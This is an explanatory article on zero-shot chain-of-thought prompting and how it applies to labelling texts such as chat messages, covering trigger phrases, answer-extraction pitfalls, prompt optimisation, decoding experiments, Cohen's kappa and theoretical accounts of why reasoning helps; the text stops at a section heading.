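# Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting for structured analysis with language models

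## Language models, prompts and structured analysis tasks

Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out reasoning before it gives an answer. The user adds a short instruction, called the trigger phrase, to the request and supplies no worked examples. The most famous trigger phrase is "Let's think step by step". The reasoning the model then writes is called the chain of thought. Researchers first tried the technique in 2022, mostly on arithmetic, logic and commonsense questions. People have since used it for tasks in which a model labels or scores each text in a collection.

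In a hypothetical economics experiment, players chat as a group before each decides how much money to put into a common pot. One of them types "I'll put in everything if you all do". A researcher with thousands of such messages wants a language model to classify each one as a promise or as empty talk. Whether the model should write some reasoning before answering depends on how language models generate text and on what a "better" label could mean when two careful readers might disagree about the message.

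### Text, one token at a time

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English words are mostly single tokens, but the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a 12-word German title that becomes 27 tokens, because a word like "Energieinhalt" splits into three. Given a sequence of tokens (the context), the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the textbook's illustration, the probabilities after "So long and thanks for" are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

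A language model generates text by repeating this step. Software splits the prompt into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through the layers of a neural network, which outputs a probability distribution over the next token. The software picks one token from that distribution, appends it to the context, and runs the network again. If the first pick was "all", then "the" has a probability of 0.77 in the next distribution. The process ends when the software picks a special token that marks the end of the response.

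There are two basic ways to pick the next token. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) defines greedy decoding as taking the most probable token at every step. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "all" would come next in roughly 44 runs out of 100 and "that" in about 8. Most systems also have a temperature setting, which controls how readily the software picks less probable tokens; a temperature of 0 amounts to greedy decoding. For the researcher with the chat messages, greedy decoding should return the same label for the same message every time, whereas sampling may return "promise" on one run and "empty talk" on the next.

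A language model labels text using the same loop, but with a very short output. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with sentiment. They give the model the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. They say prompts work better when they list the permitted answers. Their example offers the choices (P) and (N) and ends with an opening parenthesis, which makes one of those two letters by far the most likely continuation.

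The probability of a label depends on everything in the context, including what the model has generated so far. Mechanically, a chain of thought is extra context, perhaps a few hundred tokens between the message and the label. Reasoning that comes after the label cannot change it, because the software has already picked the label's tokens.

### What goes into the prompt

A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue or respond to. Much of the vocabulary for kinds of prompt comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains worked examples of the task, typically 10 to 100 in that paper's experiments. In zero-shot prompting, it contains an instruction and no examples. Neither method changes the model's weights, the numbers in the network that training sets.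 Fine-tuning does change them, usually with thousands of labelled examples or more.

Brown and colleagues called zero-shot prompting the most convenient setting but also the most challenging, and in some cases "unfairly hard". They gave the example of a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, which would leave a person unsure what the table should look like. Anyone who needs output in a fixed format has this problem. According to Jurafsky and Martin, worked examples seem to help mainly by showing the task and the output format, since even examples with wrong answers can improve results. A zero-shot prompt has no worked examples, so it has to describe both the task and the format in words.

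Direct answering means asking for the answer with no reasoning before it, and it is the usual comparison condition in experiments on chain of thought. The term "zero-shot" leaves open whether the model reasons first, so there are four combinations. For the chat message they would look like this:

| | Direct answering | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Definitions of the two labels, the message, then "Label:" | The same definitions and message, then "Let's think step by step" |
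| Few-shot | The definitions, several other messages with their labels, then the message | The definitions, several other messages with written reasoning and labels, then the message |

A fair test of the reasoning compares two cells in the same row. An experiment that compares few-shot prompts with reasoning to zero-shot prompts without it changes both the examples and the reasoning, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of either.

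### From scratchpads to chains of thought

The idea of having a model write down intermediate steps is older than the trigger phrase. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) addressed a limitation of the standard architecture, in which a network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of computation before it outputs an answer, however hard the problem. They let the model first produce intermediate tokens, which they called a scratchpad. To add 29 and 57, the model writes the steps of school addition: 9 plus 7 gives 6, carry 1; 2 plus 5 plus the carried 1 gives 8; so the answer is 86.

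The scratchpad raised accuracy in evaluating simple polynomials from 8.8% to 20.1% with four worked examples in the prompt, and from 31.8% to 50.7% in a smaller model that Nye and colleagues fine-tuned. However, when they trained a model on only 374 programming tasks to predict the output of real Python programs, the scratchpad version solved 5.1% of the test tasks and the direct version 10.3%. With about 17,000 more programs in the training data, the scratchpad version solved 17.3% and the direct version 5.1%. The model had to learn the written procedure before it could benefit from it, so most of the paper's experiments involved training.

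In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used no training. Instead, they added a few sentences of reasoning between each example question and its answer in ordinary few-shot prompts. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The usual prompt contains only the answer, 11, while theirs first includes the steps: 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model is then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. With the usual prompt, it gives the wrong answer, 27. With the reasoning included, it works through the steps and gives the correct answer, 9.

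Eight such examples, written by hand, raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Small models, if anything, got worse. A GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters fell from 4.0% to 2.4%, and Wei and colleagues described the chains of thought from small models as fluent but illogical.

A survey from September 2026, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, still distinguishes a scratchpad, a workspace whose stored results later steps reuse, from a chain of thought, in which intermediate values follow one another. The distinction probably matters little for labelling texts, since in both cases the model generates the label from a context that contains the earlier steps.

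Someone must write the examples for few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, and the results can depend on who writes them. On a toy task of tracking whether a coin is heads up, a model reached 99.6% accuracy with one co-author's examples and 71.4% with another's. Later in 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues replaced the examples with the single sentence "Let's think step by step" in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. The sentence raised one model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on a set of multi-step arithmetic problems. Developers have since trained models to produce chains of thought, and Jurafsky and Martin note that modern models do so by default. Models with this training are called reasoning models, and results about them do not necessarily apply to adding a sentence to a prompt, or vice versa.

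### Text and codebook in, record out

A structured analysis task takes a text and a codebook and returns a record with fixed fields. The codebook contains the written definitions, rules and examples that a human or machine annotator uses to assign labels. For the chat messages, it might define a promise as a statement that commits the speaker to a contribution. The record might have fields for the message's number, the label, and a rationale, which is the visible explanation stored with the label. A schema is a formal specification of such fields.

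Real codebooks can be difficult to apply. *Scaling hermeneutics* (Dunivin, 2025) uses nine codes for *New York Times* passages that mention the scholar and activist W. E. B. Du Bois. One code applies if the passage describes Du Bois as a scholar and another if it refers to his activism, but the two are hard to separate because his theoretical work was itself a tool for activists. A third code, "collective synecdoche", applies when a passage names Du Bois alongside other figures to stand for some facet of a culture, an era or an ideology. The research team developed these definitions by reading passages, testing the codes on random samples and revising them in discussion until the human coders agreed well enough. Social scientists call this work qualitative coding, and Dunivin treats it as an interpretive practice in which the categories and the research question shape each other.

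The question about the cafeteria's apples doesn't need this, because anyone who doubts the answer can count. McHugh describes the same contrast in medicine, writing about agreement between people who collect research data. Reliability is hardly a problem when they record whether a patient with sepsis survived, but it is much harder to achieve when they record how red the skin is around a wound.

The message "I'll put in everything if you all do" is a similar case to the wound. It could be labelled a "promise", because the speaker uses the first person, names an amount and commits to a future act. It could also be labelled "empty talk", because the commitment lapses if a single other player holds back, so the speaker may have risked nothing by making it. Later events do not settle the matter, since a player who then contributes nothing may have broken a promise or may never have made one.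 The researcher can add a rule that conditional commitments count as promises, which settles this message but not "I'd probably go all in if everyone else did". Labelling such messages is an interpretive task, meaning that the answer depends on judging meaning and competent people may disagree.

Most of the early evidence for chain of thought comes from tasks with a checkable answer, and there is reason for caution in extending it to other tasks. Wei and colleagues read a sample of chains of thought that had led to correct answers on word problems and found nearly all of them sound. They attributed this partly to how hard it is to reach the right number by accident. When the model only had to choose between a few options, they found it much more likely to reach a correct answer through incorrect reasoning. The same problem may arise when a model classifies a statement as a promise or empty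 talk, since it has only two options.

### Accuracy, percentage points and Cohen's kappa

Accuracy is the share of items on which the output matches a reference answer. The reference is the correct number for a word problem and a label assigned by one or more people for an interpretive task, so accuracy on interpretive tasks measures agreement with those people. Differences in accuracy are given in percentage points. For example, PaLM's rise from 17.9% to 56.9% is a gain of 39 points, although the second figure is more than three times the first.

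Raw agreement has a well-known defect. Two annotators who are only guessing will still agree some of the time, and they will agree often if one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As Banerjee (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, describes the measure, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, it discounts the observed agreement by the agreement one would expect by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label:

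$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of items on which the two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. For two labels, $p_e$ is the probability that both annotators would say "promise" plus the probability that both would say "empty talk", if each assigned labels at random at their own usual rates. The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value. The second annotator can also be a language model.

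Suppose two annotators each label 100 messages, and that their disagreements split evenly, so that each says "promise" alone equally often.

| | Both say "promise" | Both say "empty talk" | Disagree | $p_o$ | $p_e$ | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced labels | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Promises rare | 5 | 85 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

With balanced labels, each annotator says "promise" 50 times (40 jointly and 10 alone). Chance agreement is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60. When promises are rare, each annotator says "promise" only 10 times, so chance agreement rises to 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, even though raw agreement is ten percentage points higher.

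The lower kappa reflects real disagreement about promises, since the two annotators agreed on only 5 of the 15 messages that at least one of them took for a promise. In the extreme case, a model that labelled every message "empty talk" would match either annotator on 90 messages out of 100, but its kappa would be exactly 0.

Researchers often read kappa against fixed thresholds. Dunivin uses 0.6 for "substantial" agreement and 0.75 for "excellent", which puts the first pair of annotators right at the threshold for substantial agreement and the second pair well below it. But *The kappa statistic in reliability studies* (2005) lists prevalence (how common a label is) and bias (a difference in how often the two annotators use a label) among the factors that influence kappa. A kappa of 0.44 on a rare label and one of 0.60 on a common label are therefore not directly comparable, and either is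 hard to judge without the label counts. Two annotators can also have a high kappa and both be wrong. If a researcher and a model both take every conditional offer for a promise, they will agree about "I'll put in everything if you all do" whatever the player meant by it.

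## How a single instruction elicits step-by-step reasoning

Most of the early evidence for "Let's think step by step" comes from experiments that Kojima and colleagues ran in 2022, mainly on text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. That model is obsolete, and there is no reason to expect gains of the same size from a current one. The experiments still matter because they showed that the wording of the instruction and the method of extracting the answer both had large effects, and anyone who adds a reasoning step to an analysis has to choose both.

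### Two calls to the model

"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" includes a question about a juggler with 16 balls. Half are golf balls, half of the golf balls are blue, and the model has to work out how many blue golf balls there are. When the prompt ended with "The answer (arabic numerals) is", the model gave 8, which is the total number of golf balls. When it ended with "Let's think step by step", the model first worked out that there were 8 golf balls and then that 4 of them were blue.

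The better response is a paragraph, but grading hundreds of answers by computer requires a number for each. Kojima and colleagues therefore called the model twice for each question.

The reasoning call contains "Q:", the question, "A:" and the trigger phrase, in that order. The phrase therefore begins the answer, as if the model had already written it. When asked how many punches Joe throws in a fight of five three-minute rounds at 25 punches a minute, the model continued by calculating 75 punches per round and 375 in total.

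For the answer call, software joins the full first prompt, the reasoning the model just generated, and an answer prompt such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model continues with "375". The answer prompt depends on the question format. Multiple-choice questions use "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is", and yes-or-no questions use a version containing "(Yes or No)".

A parsing rule then turns this short output into the recorded answer. It takes the first number, the first capital letter that matches an option, or the first "yes" or "no". If the output were "probably 375 and 376", the rule would record 375.

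Few-shot prompts don't need the answer call because their worked examples all end with the same wording, which the model copies. Zero-shot prompting requires no written examples but needs an extra call. For the chat messages, the reasoning call would contain the definitions, the message "I'll put in everything if you all do" and the trigger phrase, and the answer call might end with "Therefore, the label (promise or empty talk) is".

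### What the phrase gained in 2022

Kojima and colleagues tested 12 datasets with greedy decoding. The largest gains were on tasks with several dependent steps. The earlier-mentioned rise from 17.7% to 78.7% was on MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic problems. On the harder word problems of GSM8K, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. On a task of joining the last letters of four names, it rose from 0.2% to 57.6%. Accuracy changed little on two arithmetic sets that don't require several steps, rising 3.4 points on one and falling 2.6 on the other.

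They also ran few-shot prompts on GSM8K, which allows a fair comparison of the four combinations of examples and reasoning:

| GSM8K accuracy (%), text-davinci-002 | Direct answering | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| Few-shot (8 examples) | 15.6 | 48.7 |

Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by about 30 points without examples and 33 with them, whereas the examples added only 5 to 8. Most of the benefit people had attributed to carefully written examples therefore seems to have come from the reasoning. Adding the phrase improved PaLM's accuracy by a similar amount, from 12.5% to 43.0%.

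Only large models benefited from the phrase. With it, accuracy climbed steeply towards the largest models, whereas without it accuracy rose slowly or not at all as models grew. Much smaller models now benefit, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the necessary size keeps shrinking as developers fine-tune models for chain of thought. For example, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, measured Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on GSM8K at 7.9% when it answered directly and 59.7% when it was instructed to reason. The second score beats the 2022 result for text-davinci-002, even though Qwen3-0.6B has only 0.6 billion parameters. The comparison slightly favours the newer model, because the training data of modern instruction-tuned models is full of step-by-step solutions, as *Soft Guidance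 Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) points out.

The phrase "Let's think step by step" lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Of the 12 datasets, this is probably one of the closest to labelling a text, since the model has to pick the best of several options that may all seem plausible. Kojima and colleagues found that the reasoning was often sensible even when the final choice was wrong.

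### How the answer prompt can create a gain

Kojima and colleagues repeated nearly all of their comparisons with a plainer answer prompt, "The answer is" (with "Therefore" in front of it after reasoning), which didn't mention the format. Some of the results changed completely. Each cell below gives accuracy with direct answering, then with the trigger phrase:

| Dataset | Answer prompt names the format | Plain answer prompt |
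|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 17.7 → 78.7 | 22.7 → 79.3 |
| GSM8K | 10.4 → 40.7 | 12.5 → 40.5 |
| Date Understanding | 49.3 → 67.5 | 33.6 → 61.8 |
| Coin Flip | 12.8 → 91.4 | 53.8 → 87.8 |
| StrategyQA | 12.7 → 54.8 | 54.3 → 52.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 → 64.6 | 72.6 → 64.0 |

StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require the model to combine several facts. With one answer prompt, reasoning appears to raise accuracy by 42 points, and with the other it lowers accuracy by 2. Accuracy with reasoning is nearly the same for both prompts, so almost all of the difference comes from the direct-answering baseline.

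A baseline of 12.7% on yes-or-no questions is suspiciously low. If the model had answered "yes" or "no" every time, reversing its answers would have given 87.3%, far better than anything else it managed on this dataset. More likely, most of its outputs contained no "yes" or "no" for the parsing rule to find. The coin-flip baseline has the same problem, but the gain on that task is still 34 points with the plain prompt. The arithmetic gains appear with either prompt, as does the loss on CommonsenseQA, which doubles with the plain one.

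Reasoning can also make the final answer harder to parse. On a CommonsenseQA question about what is necessary for getting in shape, the model reasoned about exercise, diet and sleep, and then answered "B, C, and D". The parsing rule takes the first letter, B, which happens to be the reference answer, so the software would count the response as correct. *Large Language Models are Contrastive Reasoners* (2024) has a more extreme example, in which the model reasoned and then listed all five options. The same rule would record A, the first one listed.

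This kind of error is easy to reproduce in text labelling. If the model outputs "not a promise but empty talk" for a chat message, software that searches for the first permitted label will record "promise".

Later researchers have built more careful extraction steps. *Promptception* (2025), a study of prompt sensitivity in models that read both images and text, first searches for an option letter by pattern matching and passes the response to a second model, GPT-4o mini, only if that fails. *xFinder* (2024) treats extraction as a separate task and allows "No valid answer" as a result. This option seems especially useful, because a count of invalid answers would have immediately exposed the problem with the StrategyQA baseline.

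Another weakness is that the model generates new text in the answer call, which may not match what it wrote before. *Agent Instructs Large Language Models to be General Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2023) examined cases where the task was to write a summary, and in all but one, the answer call produced a different summary from the one already in the reasoning. A label is probably easier to reproduce because it is much shorter, but a researcher who stores both the reasoning and the label should check that they match.

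Newer results can suffer from extraction problems too. In a study by He and colleagues, an instruction to reason lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 41.9% to 19.7% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. They suggest that GPQA relies only weakly on multi-step reasoning. However, 19.7% is below the score of about 25% expected from guessing, and the responses averaged 495 tokens with little variation, close to the averages of 508 and 510 for two other models. Many responses appear to have hit a length limit before reaching an answer. If so, the experiment provides little evidence on whether reasoning helps with these questions.

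### The search for better words

Kojima and colleagues compared 16 phrases on MultiArith. Nine encouraged reasoning, and their accuracy ranged from 45.7% for "The answer is after the proof" to 78.7% for "Let's think step by step". "Let's think" alone reached 57.5%. The other seven, which were misleading (such as "Don't think. Just feel.") or irrelevant (such as "Abrakadabra!"), scored between 9.3% and 18.8%, compared with 17.7% for no phrase. So the phrase's meaning matters, and adding an arbitrary sentence does not help.

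The single word "First," scored 77.3%, which is 1.4 points below the best-scoring phrase, or about eight of the 600 problems. The exact order of the top few phrases therefore means little, particularly as the comparison used one dataset and one model.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, tried to improve on "Let's think step by step" by examining the errors a model made with it. The model got 46 of 100 GSM8K problems wrong. It misunderstood 27 of these, skipped a step in 12 and miscalculated in 7. Their replacement tells the model to understand the problem, "devise a plan" and then "carry out the plan". A longer version, PS+, also tells it to extract the relevant variables and pay attention to calculation.

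With text-davinci-003, a slightly newer model, PS+ raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.4% to 59.3%. Average accuracy over six arithmetic datasets rose from 70.4% to 76.7%, close to the 77.6% achieved by few-shot prompts with handwritten reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, PS+ raised accuracy from 65.2% to 71.9%. But these figures are somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues tried several wordings per dataset. On the algebra set AQuA, for instance, three versions of PS+ scored 42.9%, 43.7% and 46.0%, and the main results report the 46.0%. More detailed instructions also don't always help. Accuracy on GSM8K was only 50.5% with an instruction to extract the variables and then solve the problem step by step, with no mention of a plan.

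The effect on the types of error is more informative than the averages. With PS+, skipped steps fell from 12 to 7 and miscalculations from 7 to 5, but misunderstood problems stayed at 27, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. This is discouraging for interpretive tasks, where the main risk is that the model misreads the text and there may be no calculation to get right.

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer, which uses software to search for the phrase. The researchers first generated reasoning with "Let's think step by step" and discarded every case with a wrong answer. A language model then proposed alternative phrases beginning with "Let's", and the software scored each one by how probable it made the remaining reasoning. The highest-scoring phrase began "Let's work this out in a step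 by step way" and added that the aim was to be sure of the right answer. It beat the original phrase by 3.3 points on MultiArith, where it reached 82.0%, and by 2.3 points on GSM8K.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, used measured accuracy to guide the search for better instructions. In their method, OPRO, one model receives the 20 best instructions so far, their scores and three example problems, then writes new instructions intended to score higher. It does this eight times per round. The software tests each new instruction on about 260 GSM8K training problems and adds it to the list with its score. One search produced the well-known instruction "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" in round 107.

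The results for Google's PaLM 2-L and text-bison can be set beside the earlier ones:

| GSM8K accuracy (%) | text-davinci-002 | PaLM 2-L | text-bison |
|---|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 10.4 | 34.0 | 56.8 |
| "Let's think step by step." | 40.7 | 71.8 | 64.4 |
| Phrase from Automatic Prompt Engineer | 43.0 | 58.8 | 65.6 |
| Best phrase from OPRO for that model | not tested | 80.2 | 68.5 |

The phrase from Automatic Prompt Engineer is slightly better than the original on two models and 13 points worse on the third. Near-paraphrases can also score very differently on a single model. On PaLM 2-L, "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5%, while "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." scored 49.4%, even though it combines two phrases that both did better. The spread is much narrower for text-bison, which had been fine-tuned on instructions and good responses to them (instruction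 tuning), unlike this version of PaLM 2-L. On text-bison, the best phrase beats no phrase by 12 points. I would not carry a phrase over from one model to another because of a published ranking. A search like OPRO's needs a few hundred items with trusted answers, which an interpretive project may not have.

OPRO also found instructions that raised accuracy without asking for reasoning. On a task about humorous misspellings of artist and film names, accuracy on the training items was 64% with no instruction, 80% with a sentence saying that one can change letters or make puns from similar-sounding words, and 82% with a version that included examples such as "Toe Abyss" for *The Abyss*. Both instructions explain what counts as a good answer, as a codebook does, though the 82% version is hardly zero-shot because it includes examples.

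### Why a phrase works at all

The simplest explanation is that the phrase changes which continuation is likely. After a question and "A:", a short answer is a likely continuation, but after "A: Let's think step by step.", a short answer would be odd and a series of steps is much more likely. On this account, the phrase raises the probability of reasoning that the model could already generate, and having that reasoning in context improves the answer. This would explain why "First," works nearly as well as a full sentence, since it's an obvious way to begin a list of steps. Automatic Prompt Engineer relies on the same idea when it scores phrases by how probable they make good reasoning.

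If the explanation is right, reasoning should also appear without any added phrase in outputs other than the model's most probable one. Wang and Zhou (2024) looked at such outputs in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*. They gave the model only "Q:", the question and "A:". They then took the ten most probable first tokens and continued from each by greedy decoding, which gave ten different responses.

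In one question, Kylar buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of that price. PaLM 2-L's greedy response was just "$60.00", which is wrong. Several alternative responses also gave 60, but one low-ranked alternative began with "We", worked through the full price and the discount, and reached the correct answer of $64.

To pick out such responses automatically, Wang and Zhou measured how decisively the model chose the tokens of its final answer:

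$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p_t^{(1)}$ and $p_t^{(2)}$ are the probabilities of the most and second most probable tokens at position $t$ of the answer. For the greedy "$60.00", the average gap was 0.029, so the top two tokens were almost equally likely. For the reasoned $64, it was 0.994. In the first 100 GSM8K questions, the response with the largest gap contained a chain of thought 88% of the time. Choosing by the probability of the whole response gave 37% accuracy on those questions, compared with 44% for greedy decoding and 72% for choosing by the gap.

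The full GSM8K results allow a comparison with prompting:

| GSM8K accuracy (%) | Mistral-7B | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no phrase | 9.9 | 34.8 |
| Ten first tokens, no phrase | 25.1 | 63.2 |
| Greedy decoding with a trigger phrase | 17.5 | 75.1 |
| Ten first tokens with a trigger phrase | 40.2 | 78.6 |

This is good evidence that the models could already reason through many of these problems and that greedy decoding hid this ability. Ordinary sampling revealed little of it because the first token nearly always led to a direct answer. With a majority vote over ten sampled responses (self-consistency), PaLM 2-L reached only 40.6%.

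The decoding experiment is weaker evidence that the phrase only raises the probability of reasoning. On PaLM 2-L, the phrase beats the decoding method by 12 points with a tenth of the computation, and on both models the combination is better than either alone. The phrase may also improve the reasoning once it has started. Or ten first tokens may be too few to find all the good responses, in which case raising the probability of reasoning could still be the full explanation. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. The exact figures also depend on the set-up, since Yang and colleagues measured 71.8% for "Let's think step by step" on the same model and dataset.

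The account has clearer limits on artificial tasks. When Wang and Zhou asked PaLM 2-L to track a coin, their decoding method raised accuracy from 70% to 94% with two possible flips, but only from 48% to 55% with four. The model could usually find a correct path when the solution took one or two steps, but became less reliable at three. Wang and Zhou argue that worked examples play a "teaching" role on such tasks because they show the model a procedure it would rarely produce by itself. A codebook also contains a procedure, unlike a bare trigger phrase, so a prompt that includes one may do some of this teaching even without examples.

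The decoding method is awkward for structured analysis because it needs access to token probabilities and a clearly identifiable answer. Wang and Zhou warn that the gap used to measure confidence is less precise for open-ended answers. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026) extends the method to free-form answers, and *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses the same confidence measure in training.

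He et al. used sparse autoencoders to look for what triggers step-by-step reasoning inside the network. These auxiliary networks re-express a model's internal activity as a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found the features that differed most between prompts with and without an instruction to reason, boosted them one at a time, and kept those that improved accuracy. In Llama-3.1-8B, boosting a single feature while the model generated its first token raised GSM8K accuracy from 24.5% to 73.3% without the instruction. Using the instruction instead gave 79.3%, with responses nearly three times as long.

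Several different wordings, including "Explain how" and "Solve carefully", activated this feature. Telling the model to use "First", "Next" and "Therefore" but not to do any actual reasoning activated it less than direct answering did. The feature therefore seems to track more than the style of a worked solution, and these results fit the idea that many phrases work by triggering the same behaviour. However, the feature didn't predict which wording would be most accurate, and boosting a feature did not always closely match the effect of prompting. In Gemma-3-12B, boosting a feature gave 70.9% and the instruction gave 92.7%.

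He and colleagues also suppressed 25 such features in Qwen3-4B while leaving the instruction in the prompt, and GSM8K accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1%. The responses stayed about as long as before, so length alone can't explain why reasoning helps. But suppressing 25 features throughout the prompt and response is a much cruder intervention than boosting one feature at one token, and some of the drop may come from general damage to the model.

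## Why written reasoning changes the answer, and on which tasks

A trigger phrase makes reasoning more likely, but that doesn't explain why reasoning improves the answer. The model receives no new information while it writes, since every word of the chain of thought comes from the same network that could have answered at once. Researchers have offered two main explanations, one based on how much the network can compute before it answers and the other on which facts occurred together in its training data. Both imply large gains on some tasks and little or no gain on others, which is roughly what experiments have found.

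### One chain out of many

Let $x$ be the prompt, $z$ a chain of thought and $a$ an answer. If the model reasons first, the probability that it ends with answer $a$ is

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, z)$$

The sum covers every chain the model might write. The first factor is the probability of writing a particular chain, and the second is the probability of the answer once that chain is in the context. A single run samples one chain and answers from it, without computing the sum.

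Suppose Ana puts $12 into the common pot, Ben puts in twice as much as Ana, and Cal puts in $5 less than Ben. The pot then holds 12 + 24 + 19 = $55. With some invented probabilities, the formula works out like this:

| Chain of thought | Probability of the chain | Probability of "55" after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben $24, Cal $19 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.784 |
| Ben $24, Cal $29 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
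| Anything else | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

The products add up to about 0.79. But a run that draws the second chain will almost certainly end in 65, because 12 + 24 + 29 = 65. Written steps make the answer they imply more likely, even when the steps are wrong.

Written reasoning can change the average probability of an answer because a language model's outputs don't have to be consistent with each other. In ordinary probability theory, averaging over an intermediate variable gives the same result as leaving it out. But the probability of "55" straight after the question is a separate output of the network, and could be 0.2 while the sum above is 0.79. This inconsistency doesn't explain why the direct output is so often the worse of the two.

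### How much a network can compute before it answers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. The scratchpad was meant to work around this limit. To answer "55" directly, the model has to calculate 24 from 12, then 19 from 24, then the total, all in one pass through those layers. If it first writes "Ben put in $24", that result becomes input, and the next pass can start from it.

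Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, formalized this intuition for two tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They proved that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer these problems directly at every length, unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. But a small transformer that writes out the steps can solve them at any length; five layers are enough for the expressions and four for the equations. The obstacle to answering directly is how little of the arithmetic the network can do in parallel, rather than the total amount. Feng and colleagues describe the written steps as increasing the network's "effective depth", because each output becomes part of the input.

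How much this helps depends on the number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compared that number with the length of the input:

- If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer gains very little, and they knew of no concrete problem where it would help.
- If it grows in proportion to the input, the transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one by one and updates a fixed set of states.
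- If it grows as a polynomial in the input length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) similarly proved, in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, that a fixed-depth transformer writing $T$ steps can compute anything that a circuit of $T$ logic gates can. They also trained transformers on four tasks. One was addition with a fixed modulus, which splits easily into parallel parts, and a single layer could solve its simplest version without written steps. The other three tasks were serial. One of them was combining a series of rearrangements, like tracking the order of five cups as someone shuffles them. On all three, a shallow network succeeded when it wrote out the steps, while direct answering needed a very deep network or failed altogether.

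Feng and colleagues' impossibility result assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes of problem, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. Li and colleagues avoid this assumption for networks with lower numerical precision. The theorems show what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, but not whether training would produce that setting. They also describe what happens as problems grow without limit. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) calculated that one related bound would start to apply to a real 7-billion-parameter model only when the prompt length is a number with more than 10³⁴ digits.

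Kurtulush therefore tested the idea on ordinary benchmarks, using three models from 2024 that had no training as reasoning models. Direct answers to most of the questions had a cap of 32 tokens, which left no room for working. For the largest model, Qwen-2.5-32B, accuracy on GSM8K depended on the number of calculations in the reference solution:

| GSM8K accuracy (%) | 1 step | 2–3 steps | 4–6 steps | 7 or more |
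|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 54.2 | 53.8 | 18.0 | 7.1 |
| Chain of thought | 97.9 | 94.8 | 91.5 | 92.9 |

Direct accuracy falls sharply after three steps, while accuracy with reasoning barely changes. This pattern is clear even though the last column covers only 14 problems. The results were similar when Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the problems, so memorised answers can't explain the gap. As Kurtulush acknowledges, the design doesn't separate the effect of the reasoning's content from that of the extra computation that comes with any longer output. The number of steps also can't fully explain the benefit, because reasoning adds 44 points even on the single-calculation problems in the first column.

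### Facts that rarely appear together

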